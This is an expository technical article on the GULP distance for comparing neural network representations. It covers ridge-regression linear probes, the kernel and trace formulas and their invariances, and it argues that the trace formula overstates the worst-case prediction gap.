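# Comparing neural network representations by the linear predictors they support

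## Background: network features and the linear predictors fitted on them

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, or features, and each belongs to one unit (a "neuron"). For a given layer of a trained network, each input, such as a photograph, produces a vector of activations. The function that maps inputs to these vectors is called a *representation*, or feature map, and is usually written $\phi$ for one network and $\psi$ for another. If the layer has $k$ units, $\phi(x)$ is a vector of $k$ numbers for each input $x$.

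Researchers compare representations to find out what different networks have in common. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks of the same design learn similar features from different random starting weights, and whether a layer in one design has a counterpart in another. Measures such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and the Procrustes distance compare the geometry of the features. Another approach is to fit simple predictors on the features of both networks and measure how far their predictions differ. The best-known distance of this kind is GULP, which Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues introduced in *GULP* (2022).

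### Why the units do not line up

The numbering of hidden units is arbitrary, so we can't compare two networks by matching unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. A network with one hidden layer computes $x \mapsto W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ applies the same nonlinear function to each unit separately. Swapping two rows of $W_1$ and the two matching columns of $W_2$ swaps two hidden units but leaves the output unchanged for every input. A hidden layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and random initialization makes none of them more likely than the others.

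Some parts of a network allow more than reordering, as Zhao, Walters and Yu show in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). When one linear layer feeds another with no nonlinearity between them, the hidden vector can be multiplied by any invertible matrix $g$ as long as the next layer undoes it: $W_2 g^{-1} g W_1 = W_2 W_1$. Rotation is an intermediate case. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the example of RMSNorm, a step in many language models that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotating a vector doesn't change its size, so a rotation before the step and the reverse rotation after it cancel out.

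An *orthogonal transformation* is multiplication by a square matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Examples include rotations, reflections and reorderings of the units. Orthogonal transformations preserve the inner product of any two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates), and therefore all lengths, distances and angles.

Researchers disagree about how much of this freedom a comparison should ignore. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should ignore orthogonal transformations but not arbitrary invertible ones. Their reason is that, if the initial weights are Gaussian, a fixed rotation of the activations preserves the distribution of training paths, while an arbitrary linear transformation does not. But even rotations can matter. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) mentions word vectors whose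 axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", where a rotation would mix meaningful axes.

The two layers may also have different widths. If one has 512 units and the other has 2,048, their units can't be paired one-to-one. Both networks can take the same inputs, such as a shared set of photographs, so any comparison has to use those inputs.

### Transfer and linear probes

Large trained networks are often used for tasks other than the one they were trained on. In *feature-based transfer*, an engineer freezes the network's weights, runs new data through it, and fits a small predictor on the resulting features. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes the simplest version, which trains only a single linear layer and which researchers often run first to check the quality of the features. A linear predictor fitted on a network's frozen features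 is called a *linear probe*. For a real-valued target, it has the form $x \mapsto \beta^\top \phi(x)$, a sum of the features $\phi(x)$ weighted by $\beta$.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, called a probe, at each of many layers of a network, without affecting the network itself. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth, and it fell at nearly every block in between. Later layers are computed from earlier ones, so they cannot hold more information about the picture. The error falls because the information becomes easier for a linear predictor to use.

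A probe is good evidence of what a simple downstream predictor could do with a network's features, but weaker evidence of what the network itself does with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the evidence from probes correlational, because high accuracy shows that the probe can decode a property from the activations but not whether the network's own computation depends on that property.

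The larger difficulty in comparing networks is that a probe's result depends on the task. Alain and Bengio describe probing as a question with a blank, which the experimenter fills with the property to look for. Changing that property can reverse the ranking of networks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports linear probes on its own image network, trained without labels, and on PEcore, which was trained on captioned images. On ImageNet classification, PEcore was slightly more accurate, at 89.3% against 88.4%. On ADE20k, where the probe must label every region of a scene, DINOv3 scored 55.9 and PEcore 38.9 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the true regions.

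Part of that reversal may come from the features, since the first probe uses one summary vector per image and the second uses one vector per patch. But rankings also reverse between whole-image classification tests. SigLIP 2, another caption-trained network, beat the older DINOv2 on ImageNet (89.1% to 87.3%) but lost to it on iNaturalist 2021, a species-recognition test (82.7% to 86.1%).

Adding tasks makes a ranking of networks more reliable, but only up to a point. *IRIS* (2026) pools the scores of six frozen image networks over nine deliberately varied tasks, but warns that the ranking may change with a different selection of tasks. *Task Priors* (Patel and Balestriero, 2025) objects to judging networks on a few hand-picked benchmarks and proposes using a probability distribution over all possible labellings of the data instead.

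Two probes with the same accuracy can also disagree on many inputs. On a yes-or-no task, two probes that are each right 90% of the time will differ on a fifth of the inputs if they never err on the same one. Finding out whether two networks are interchangeable for a downstream user therefore requires comparing the probes' predictions.

### Inputs, tasks and scale

To compare networks over many tasks, Boix-Adserà and colleagues draw the inputs $X$ from a fixed probability distribution, in practice a fixed dataset such as the ImageNet photographs. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over that distribution. Two networks might agree on photographs but differ on X-ray images, so the distance between them is always relative to a particular distribution of inputs.

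A *task* is a real-valued target function $\eta$: for each input $x$, the number $\eta(x)$ is what a predictor should output. "Is there a cat in the picture?" becomes a task if $\eta$ is 1 for pictures with a cat and −1 for the rest. When labels are noisy, $\eta(x)$ is the average label for the input $x$. Under squared error the noise adds the same constant to every predictor's loss, so it has no influence on which predictor is best. The size of a task is its norm,

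$$\|\eta\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\eta(X)^2},$$

which equals 1 for the cat task. Some limit on the norm is necessary, because doubling $\eta$ doubles the predictions of both probes and so doubles the difference between them.

Subtracting each unit's average activation gives the features mean zero, $\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X) = 0$, and dividing all the features by one common number then gives them total variance 1, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(X)\|^2 = 1$. Because the features are centred, the probes can omit the constant term, which would equal the mean of $\eta$ for both networks and cancel in the difference between their predictions.

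The *covariance matrix* of the features is the $k \times k$ table

$$\Sigma_\phi = \mathbb{E}\,\phi(X)\phi(X)^\top .$$

The covariance matrix has each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere. A total variance of 1 means that the diagonal entries add up to 1.

### Ridge regression

Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest mean squared error. It becomes unstable when the features hardly vary in some direction, or when two units are near-copies of each other, since huge weights of opposite sign then fit about as well as small ones. *Ridge regression* puts a price on the size of the weights. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, credits the method to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970. For a task $\eta$ it chooses

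$$\beta_\lambda = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\big(\beta^\top \phi(X) - \eta(X)\big)^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda > 0$ is the regularisation strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in closed form:

$$\beta_\lambda = (\Sigma_\phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\phi(X)\eta(X).$$

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single feature, of mean zero and variance $s$. Write $b$ for its weight and $c$ for the average of feature times target. The quantity to minimise is

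$$b^2 (s + \lambda) - 2bc + \|\eta\|^2 ,$$

and the minimum is at $b = c/(s+\lambda)$. Without the penalty it would be at $b = c/s$. The ridge prediction is therefore the least-squares prediction times

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{variance} + \lambda}.$$

With many features the same thing happens along each *principal direction*. These are perpendicular axes in feature space, the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_\phi$, and the coordinates of the features along different axes are uncorrelated. The penalty $\|\beta\|^2$ is a sum of squares along any set of perpendicular axes, so the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems. Let $s_j$ be the variance along the $j$th axis, and let $u_j(x)$ be the coordinate along it, rescaled to variance 1. Then

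$$\beta_\lambda^\top \phi(x) = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda}\; a_j\, u_j(x), \qquad a_j = \mathbb{E}\,u_j(X)\eta(X).$$

The number $a_j$ is the part of the task that lies along the axis, and least squares would reproduce it in full. Ridge regression keeps most of it where the features vary a lot and little of it where they vary little:

| Variance along the direction | λ = 0.000001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
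|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

*Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) calls this a smooth filter, unlike methods that keep the few strongest directions unchanged and discard the rest. The filter goes from mostly keeping a component to mostly removing it where the variance is about equal to $\lambda$. The total variance is 1, so a layer that spreads it evenly over a thousand directions has 0.001 in each. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a probe on that layer keeps about 9% of every component.

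The scale of $\lambda$ depends on whether the squared errors are averaged or summed over the $n$ data points. The formula above averages them. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) also uses the average. Hastie sums them, so his $\lambda$ is $n$ times as large for the same fit. With 10,000 images, $\lambda = 0.01$ here corresponds to 100 in his formulas.

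Rotating the features doesn't change ridge predictions, because the best weights rotate with the features and the penalty stays the same. Harvey and colleagues point out that the changes typical similarity measures ignore are close to the ones that leave such a decoder's accuracy unchanged. Stretching the features, however, can change the predictions. If the features along a direction with variance 0.01 are multiplied by 10, and all the features are then rescaled to total variance 1, the shrinkage factor for that direction at $\lambda = 0.01$ rises from 0.50 to 0.98. Ridge predictions are therefore invariant to orthogonal transformations but not to invertible linear transformations in general, which is the distinction Kornblith and colleagues want similarity measures to make.

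### From predictions to a distance

One can also do the whole calculation without referring to individual units. For $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the *Gram matrix* $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of inner products $\phi(x_i)^\top \phi(x_j)$, one for every pair of inputs. An orthogonal transformation of the features leaves it unchanged. Its size depends on the number of inputs and not on the number of units, so a layer of 512 units and a layer of 2,048 have tables of the same shape. Hastie shows that the fitted values of a ridge regression depend on the features only through this table. With averaged errors they are

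$$K (K + n\lambda I)^{-1} y ,$$

where $y$ lists the target values on the $n$ inputs. If two networks have the same Gram matrix, their ridge probes give the same fitted values on those inputs for every task.

A distance based on such predictions is zero between a network and a rotated copy of it, even though their activations differ. A distance that permits this is called a *pseudometric*. It is zero from any object to itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Unlike an ordinary metric, it can also be zero between objects that are not identical. The triangle inequality is useful for sorting dozens of networks into groups, since two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

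A researcher with one specific task may only need to fit a ridge probe to each network's features and compare the probes' outputs. But most features are used for many tasks, including some not yet thought of. This raises the question of whether a single number can bound how much two networks' probes would disagree on any task.

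## The definition of the distance and the formula that computes it

Boix-Adserà and colleagues get such a number by considering the worst possible task. Take two representations, $\phi$ with $k$ units and $\psi$ with $\ell$ units, both centred and scaled to total variance 1, and choose one regularisation strength $\lambda > 0$ for both. For a task $\eta$, let $\beta_\lambda$ be the ridge weights on $\phi$ and $\gamma_\lambda$ the ridge weights on $\psi$. The *prediction gap* for that task is the root-mean-square difference between the two probes' predictions. The distance is the largest gap over all tasks of norm at most 1:

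$$d_\lambda(\phi,\psi) = \sup_{\|\eta\|\le 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big(\beta_\lambda^\top\phi(X) - \gamma_\lambda^\top\psi(X)\big)^2 \Big)^{1/2}.$$

The name is a recursive acronym for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing", and "uniform" refers to the supremum, which covers every task at once.

Both regressions are population regressions, meaning they average over the whole distribution of inputs. The distance therefore depends on the two networks, the input distribution and $\lambda$, but not on a particular training set.

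A small distance between two networks is not evidence that either is good, because the gap compares the probes with each other and not with the target. If a task is uncorrelated with every feature of both networks, both ridge probes predict zero for every input, so the gap is zero even though neither network is useful for the task.

The definition doesn't provide a way to find the worst task, and checking every task is impossible because there are infinitely many. To derive a computable formula, it helps to separate the part of a ridge prediction that depends on the task from the part that depends on the network.

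### Ridge regression as an operator on tasks

Putting the closed-form ridge weights into the prediction $\beta_\lambda^\top\phi(x)$ gives

$$(T_\phi\,\eta)(x) = \phi(x)^\top (\Sigma_\phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\eta(X)].$$

The rightmost factor in the formula, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\eta(X)]$, lists the average product of each of the $k$ features with the target. Multiplying this list by $(\Sigma_\phi+\lambda I)^{-1}$ gives the ridge weights, and the inner product of these weights with $\phi(x)$ is the prediction for the input $x$.

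The task appears only in the expectation, and expectations are linear. The prediction for a sum of two tasks is therefore the sum of their separate predictions, and doubling the target doubles the prediction. This makes $T_\phi$ a *linear operator*, which takes one function of the input (the task) and returns another (the probe's predictions). It depends only on the network, the input distribution and $\lambda$, not on the task.

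Along the principal directions the operator simply applies the ridge shrinkage factors. With $u_j$ and $s_j$ as before (the rescaled coordinate along the $j$th direction and the variance along it),

$$T_\phi\,u_j = \frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}\,u_j .$$

The operator maps any function uncorrelated with all the features to zero. Every task is a weighted sum of the $u_j$ plus such a function, so these two facts fully describe the operator.

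The prediction gap for the task $\eta$ is now the norm of $T_\phi\eta - T_\psi\eta$. Because both operators are linear, this equals the norm of $D\eta$, where

$$D = T_\phi - T_\psi .$$

Comparing the two networks over all tasks now means measuring the size of the operator $D$. On a finite set of $n$ inputs, a task is a list of $n$ target values, and $T_\phi$ is the $n\times n$ matrix $K(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}$ that turns targets into fitted values. $D$ is the difference between the two networks' matrices. Harvey and colleagues work mainly with these matrices and set up the version for functions in an appendix, where the same operators act on $\eta$.

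### The kernel formula

A matrix has entries, and one can measure its size by squaring them and adding them up. An operator on functions has something similar. Moving $\phi(x)^\top(\Sigma_\phi+\lambda I)^{-1}$ inside the expectation gives

$$(T_\phi\,\eta)(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[k_\phi(x,X')\,\eta(X')\big], \qquad k_\phi(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top(\Sigma_\phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x').$$

Here $X'$ is a random input from the same distribution. The number $k_\phi(x,x')$ is the weight of the target value at $x'$ in the prediction for $x$. If $x$ is a photograph of a cat, the target values of photographs with similar features get large positive weights, and those of photographs with opposite features get negative weights. A function of two inputs used this way is called a *kernel*.

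The kernel of $D$ is $k_\phi - k_\psi$. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show in a lemma that their formula for the squared distance is the mean square of this difference,

$$d_\lambda^2(\phi,\psi) = \mathbb{E}\big(k_\phi(X,X') - k_\psi(X,X')\big)^2,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent inputs. In words: pick two photographs at random, look up how much weight each network's ridge probe gives to the second when predicting for the first, and average the squared difference over many pairs.

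### The trace formula

The version people actually compute follows from expanding the square. Take the part that involves only $\phi$, and write $A$ for $(\Sigma_\phi+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Then

$$k_\phi(X,X')^2 = \phi(X)^\top A\,\phi(X')\,\phi(X')^\top A\,\phi(X).$$

Averaging over $X'$ replaces the middle product $\phi(X')\phi(X')^\top$ with $\Sigma_\phi$. What remains is a single number, so it equals its own *trace* (the sum of the diagonal entries of a square matrix). Inside a trace the last factor may move to the front. Averaging over $X$ then gives $\operatorname{tr}(A\,\Sigma_\phi A\,\Sigma_\phi)$. The part that involves only $\psi$ works the same way, and the mixed part needs one more table, the *cross-covariance* $\Sigma_{\phi\psi} = \mathbb{E}\,\phi(X)\psi(X)^\top$, which has $k$ rows and $\ell$ columns. With $\Sigma^{-\lambda}$ as shorthand for $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$, the result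 is

$$d_\lambda^2(\phi,\psi) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_\phi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_\phi\Sigma_\phi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_\phi\big) + \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_\psi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_\psi\Sigma_\psi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_\psi\big) - 2\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_\phi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_{\phi\psi}\Sigma_\psi^{-\lambda}\Sigma_{\phi\psi}^\top\big).$$

All three traces become readable in principal coordinates. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025), in *Uniform Kernel Prober*, a paper that extends GULP to kernel ridge regression, write out the version for a finite dataset. The population version has the same shape. Let $f_i$ be the shrinkage factors of $\phi$, let $g_j$ be those of $\psi$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the correlation between the $i$th principal coordinate of $\phi$ and the $j$th of $\psi$. Then

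$$d_\lambda^2(\phi,\psi) = \sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_j g_j^2 - 2\sum_{i,j} f_i\,g_j\,c_{ij}^2 .$$

The sum of the $f_i^2$ roughly counts the directions in which a probe on $\phi$ can still predict after shrinkage, and the sum of the $g_j^2$ does the same for $\psi$. The double sum measures overlap. It's large when directions that survive shrinkage in one network correlate strongly with directions that survive it in the other.

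Suppose each network has a single feature of variance 1, and the correlation between the two features is 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.01$ both shrinkage factors are 0.99, and the distance is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.99^2 \times (1-0.81)}$, or about 0.61. A correlation of −0.9 gives the same distance, because the distance depends only on the square of the correlation. It should ignore the sign, since a linear probe can use a feature and its negative equally well.

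The trace formula does not depend on a task. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur stress that computing it requires only unlabelled inputs and their activations, so all the labelled data can be used for training.

All the experiments in the 2022 paper use the trace formula, with expectations replaced by averages over a sample of inputs. Below, "GULP distance" means the value of this formula. Boix-Adserà and colleagues present this value as equal to the largest prediction gap in their definition, but that claim needs a separate check.

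### Why it behaves like a distance

The triangle inequality follows almost immediately from the kernel formula, which assigns each representation $\phi$ a function of two inputs, $k_\phi$. The GULP distance is the root-mean-square difference between two such functions. On a dataset of three inputs, each function would be a table of nine numbers, and the distance between two tables would be the straight-line distance in nine dimensions, up to a constant factor. With infinitely many inputs, the functions lie in a *Hilbert space*, an infinite-dimensional space in which lengths, angles and straight-line distances work as in ordinary geometry. Straight-line distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the GULP distance has both properties too.

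Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur point out that this lets laboratories reuse each other's measurements. If one laboratory finds that network A is 0.1 from a baseline network, and another finds that network B is 0.5 from the same baseline, then A and B are between 0.4 and 0.6 apart, although nobody has compared them directly. Both laboratories must have used the same $\lambda$ and input distribution.

The distance also inherits the invariance of ridge predictions to rotation, and the algebra shows what the penalty has to do with it. If $U$ is an orthogonal matrix, the covariance of $U\phi$ is $U\Sigma_\phi U^\top$. Since $UU^\top = I$, the penalty term $\lambda I$ can be written as $\lambda UU^\top$, so

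$$(U\Sigma_\phi U^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} = U(\Sigma_\phi+\lambda I)^{-1}U^\top .$$

Rotating the network by $U$ leaves the kernel $k_\phi$ unchanged, because every $U$ meets a $U^\top$ and cancels. A general invertible matrix $M$ does not cancel when $\lambda > 0$, because $\lambda I$ is not equal to $\lambda MM^\top$. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty term and $M$ cancels too, so the GULP distance can detect stretching only because of the penalty on the size of the weights. Shifting a whole layer by a constant vector, or multiplying all of it by one number, never changes the distance, because the initial centring and scaling undo both.

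### When the distance is zero

For $\lambda > 0$, the converse also holds: if the GULP distance between two representations is zero, an orthogonal transformation turns one into the other. Suppose the distance is zero. Then the kernels $k_\phi$ and $k_\psi$ agree on almost every pair of inputs, so the operators $T_\phi$ and $T_\psi$ are the same. They therefore shrink the same functions $u_j$ by the same factors $f_j$. For positive $\lambda$ each factor reveals the variance behind it, because solving $f = s/(s+\lambda)$ for $s$ gives

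$$s = \frac{\lambda f}{1-f}.$$

So the two networks also have the same variances $s_j$ along the same $u_j$. The inner product of two feature vectors is $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x') = \sum_j s_j\,u_j(x)\,u_j(x')$, so it is the same in both networks for almost every pair of inputs. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products have the same lengths and angles, so a rotation or reflection maps one set onto the other.

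Boix-Adserà and colleagues give a longer proof of this result that uses a matrix equation, but it also depends on the fact that $s/(s+\lambda)$ determines $s$. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur prove a general statement that implies the result. In the linear case, it means that the distance is zero exactly when the plain inner products agree.

The 2022 theorem adds that the two representations must have the same number of dimensions, which is true only after discarding directions in which the features don't vary, as the paper does at the start. For example, if you duplicate every unit in a layer of 512 and divide all the values by $\sqrt 2$, the new layer has 1,024 units but the same inner products, so its GULP distance from the original is zero. Half of the new layer's dimensions have no variance and are discarded.

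At $\lambda = 0$, every direction with nonzero variance has a shrinkage factor of exactly 1, so the factors no longer depend on the size of the variance. The distance is then zero whenever an invertible linear map connects the two representations.

### An example with two features

A small example shows what happens between these two cases. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be uncorrelated functions of the input, each with mean zero and variance 1. Network A has the features $\sqrt{0.9}\,u_1$ and $\sqrt{0.1}\,u_2$, so 90% of its variance lies along $u_1$. Network B has the features $\sqrt{0.5}\,u_1$ and $\sqrt{0.5}\,u_2$. Both have total variance 1. The two networks contain the same information, since shrinking A's first feature and stretching its second gives B.

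The principal coordinates of the two networks match, so the squared distance is simply the squared difference between the shrinkage factors for $u_1$ plus the squared difference between those for $u_2$:

| λ | A, factor for $u_1$ | A, factor for $u_2$ | B, factor for both | GULP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.980 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.34 |
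| 1 | 0.474 | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.05 |

In the row for $\lambda = 0.1$, when the task is $u_2$, the probe on A predicts half of it and the probe on B predicts 83%, a gap of 0.33. When the task is $u_1$, the probes predict 90% and 83% respectively, a gap of 0.07. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, which is 0.34. Nearly all of it comes from $u_2$, the function that A represents weakly.

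The distance rises and then falls as $\lambda$ grows. For a direction that has variance $s$ in one network and $t$ in the other, the difference between the two factors is

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda} - \frac{t}{t+\lambda} = \frac{\lambda\,(s-t)}{(s+\lambda)(t+\lambda)} .$$

The difference is close to zero when $\lambda$ is far below both variances, because neither probe shrinks the component much, and when $\lambda$ is far above both, because each probe shrinks it almost to nothing. The difference is greatest at $\lambda = \sqrt{st}$, which lies between the two variances. There, one network's probe removes most of the component and the other's keeps most of it. For $u_2$, the maximum is at $\lambda = \sqrt{0.1\times 0.5}$, or about 0.22. The total distance reaches its maximum of about 0.40 near $\lambda = 0.25$.

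After the peak, the GULP distance between A and B falls, but their predictions keep moving apart relative to their size, so the fall doesn't mean the networks are becoming more similar. The square root of $\sum_i f_i^2$ measures the overall size of a network's predictions. The distance between A and B is about 31% of the two networks' average on this measure at $\lambda = 0.1$, 59% at $\lambda = 1$, and 68% at $\lambda = 10$. A distance of 0.28 at one $\lambda$ therefore can't be compared directly with 0.34 at another, though different pairs of networks can be compared at the same $\lambda$.

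### What counts as a large λ

The penalty $\lambda = 0.01$ was light in the example, but it usually isn't for a real network, because the shrinkage factor along each principal direction depends only on the ratio of $\lambda$ to the variance in that direction (an eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\phi$). With $k$ features, these variances average $1/k$, so they get smaller as the layer gets wider.

Suppose the same pattern has 1,000 features instead of two. In network A, 500 directions have variance 0.0018 and 500 have variance 0.0002, and in network B all 1,000 have variance 0.001. Every eigenvalue is 1/500 of its value in the two-feature example, so the peak moves from $\lambda = 0.25$ to about 0.0005. The shrinkage at $\lambda = 0.01$ is the same as it was at $\lambda = 5$ with two features, which is strong enough that both probes' predictions are close to zero.

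The ImageNet networks that Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared have between 400 and 4,096 features in the layer they used, and the values of $\lambda$ in the paper run from one millionth to 1. For a direction of average variance, the shares that a ridge probe keeps are:

| λ | 400 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| 0.0001 | 96% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.02% |

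At $\lambda = 1$, an average direction contributes almost nothing, and the distance depends on the few directions with the most variance. At $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, almost every direction counts nearly in full, however little the features vary along it. The average is a rough guide because the variance in a layer may be very unevenly spread. If a layer of 2,048 units had most of its variance in 20 directions, those would have eigenvalues near 0.05, and a probe at $\lambda = 0.01$ would keep more than 80% of each and lose nearly all of the rest.

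Width also affects comparisons between layers. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a layer that spreads its variance evenly over 400 directions keeps about eight times as much of each component as one that spreads it evenly over 4,096. Some of the GULP distance between two such layers comes from this difference in shrinkage.

The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the features, so a value copied from one setting to another may need rescaling. A ridge probe with penalty $\lambda'$ on raw features of total variance $V$ is the same as one with penalty $\lambda'/V$ on features scaled to total variance 1. If 1,000 units have variance 1 each, a penalty of 1 on the raw features corresponds to $\lambda = 0.001$ in the GULP distance. The 2022 paper's definition sets the total variance to 1, but a later passage on the Procrustes distance mistakenly gives it as $k$. If the total variance were $k$,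 the average eigenvalue would be 1, and $\lambda = 0.01$ would be a light penalty.

An engineer who fits probes on the raw features of two networks with the same penalty generally uses a different $\lambda$, in this sense, for each network. If one layer has total variance 1,000 and the other has 10, a raw penalty of 1 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.001$ for the first and $\lambda = 0.1$ for the second. The GULP distance applies a single $\lambda$ to both, so it describes a different pair of probes from the ones the engineer fitted.

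## What the distance guarantees across prediction tasks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues present GULP as giving "uniform control over the difference in prediction performance" between two representations. They are right that if the distance is 0.1, the two ridge probes differ by at most 0.1 in root-mean-square terms on every task of norm at most 1. The paper also makes the stronger claim that the trace formula equals the largest prediction gap, which is wrong. The formula gives a larger number, sometimes much larger, and its meaning is closer to an average over tasks than to a maximum.

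### The largest gap is a single eigenvalue

The operator $D = T_\phi - T_\psi$ maps a task to the difference between the two probes' predictions. On a finite set of inputs it is a symmetric matrix, and the population version is also symmetric. There are therefore uncorrelated functions $e_1, \dots, e_m$, each of norm 1, with $D e_i = \mu_i e_i$, where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of $D$. At most $k + \ell$ eigenvalues are nonzero, because every prediction is a combination of the two networks' $k + \ell$ features.

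Take a task $\eta$ of norm 1, and let $a_i = \mathbb{E}\,e_i(X)\eta(X)$ be the part of it that lies along $e_i$. The squared prediction gap is then

$$\|D\eta\|^2 = \sum_i \mu_i^2 a_i^2, \qquad \sum_i a_i^2 \le 1 .$$

To make this as large as possible, the whole task should lie along the function with the largest $\mu_i^2$. The trace formula adds up all the $\mu_i^2$ instead, in the same way that the squared entries of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues:

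$$(\text{worst-case gap})^2 = \max_i \mu_i^2, \qquad d_\lambda^2(\phi,\psi) = \sum_i \mu_i^2 .$$

Mathematicians call the worst-case gap the *operator norm* of $D$ and the GULP distance its *Hilbert–Schmidt norm*.

The squared worst-case gap and the value from the trace formula differ even when each network has only one feature. If both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and $\lambda = 1$, then both shrinkage factors are 0.5. The eigenvalues of $D$ are $\pm 0.5\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = \pm 0.4$, so the squared worst-case gap is 0.16. The trace formula gives $0.25 + 0.25 - 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.36 = 0.32$, which is exactly twice as large.

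### The step in the proof that fails

Write $h_x(x') = k_\phi(x,x') - k_\psi(x,x')$ for the difference between the two kernels. The two predictions for an input $x$ differ by $\mathbb{E}[h_x(X')\eta(X')]$. For one particular photograph $x$, the task that pushes the predictions furthest apart is the one proportional to $h_x$, and the squared difference it produces is $\mathbb{E}\,h_x(X')^2$. In their appendix, Boix-Adserà and colleagues insert this value for every photograph and then average over photographs. In effect they replace

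$$\sup_{\|\eta\|\le 1} \mathbb{E}_X\big(\mathbb{E}_{X'}[h_X(X')\eta(X')]\big)^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_X \sup_{\|\eta\|\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{X'}[h_X(X')\eta(X')]\big)^2 .$$

In the right-hand expression, the task can change from one photograph to the next, whereas a real task is one fixed function. An average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of an average. The two are equal only if a single task is the worst for almost every photograph, which means that $D$ has at most one nonzero eigenvalue.

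For $\lambda > 0$ and two networks at a nonzero distance, $D$ has at least two nonzero eigenvalues. If it had only one, and that one were positive, the probe on $\phi$ would keep at least as much of every task as the probe on $\psi$, and more of some. Ridge regression keeps more only where the features vary more, so $\phi$ would need a larger total variance than $\psi$. This is impossible because the scaling sets both total variances to 1. The trace formula therefore overstates the worst-case gap, except when both are zero.

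No correction seems to have appeared. Boix-Adserà and colleagues kept both the definition and the formula in the conference version, and Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur stated the same equality between them for kernel ridge regression in 2025. Harvey and colleagues derive the formula as an average over tasks but don't mention that the 2022 definition takes a maximum.

The triangle inequality, the invariance to rotation and the description of pairs at distance zero still hold, because they all follow from the kernel formula, which is correct for the GULP distance. The GULP distance is also a valid upper bound on the prediction gap for every task of norm at most 1, because a sum of squares is never smaller than its largest term.

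### How loose the bound is

The sum has at most $k + \ell$ terms, so the squared GULP distance is at most $k + \ell$ times the squared worst-case gap. The distance can be up to about 28 times the worst-case gap for two layers of 400 features, and up to about 90 times for two layers of 4,096 features.

A third quantity helps to interpret the other two. Suppose someone draws tasks of norm 1 at random from all the combinations of $e_1, \dots, e_m$, favouring no direction. The average squared prediction gap is then $d_\lambda^2/m$, and so

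$$\frac{d_\lambda}{\sqrt m} \;\le\; \text{worst-case gap} \;\le\; d_\lambda .$$

The left-hand side is the root-mean-square gap over those random tasks, listed as "average gap" in the table below. The table includes the two-feature networks A and B from the previous section and their 1,000-feature versions.

| Pair of networks | λ | Average gap | Worst-case gap | GULP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
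| One feature each, correlation 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| A and B with two features | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| A and B with 1,000 features | 0.0002 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 features each, equal variances, no correlation between the networks | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 22 |

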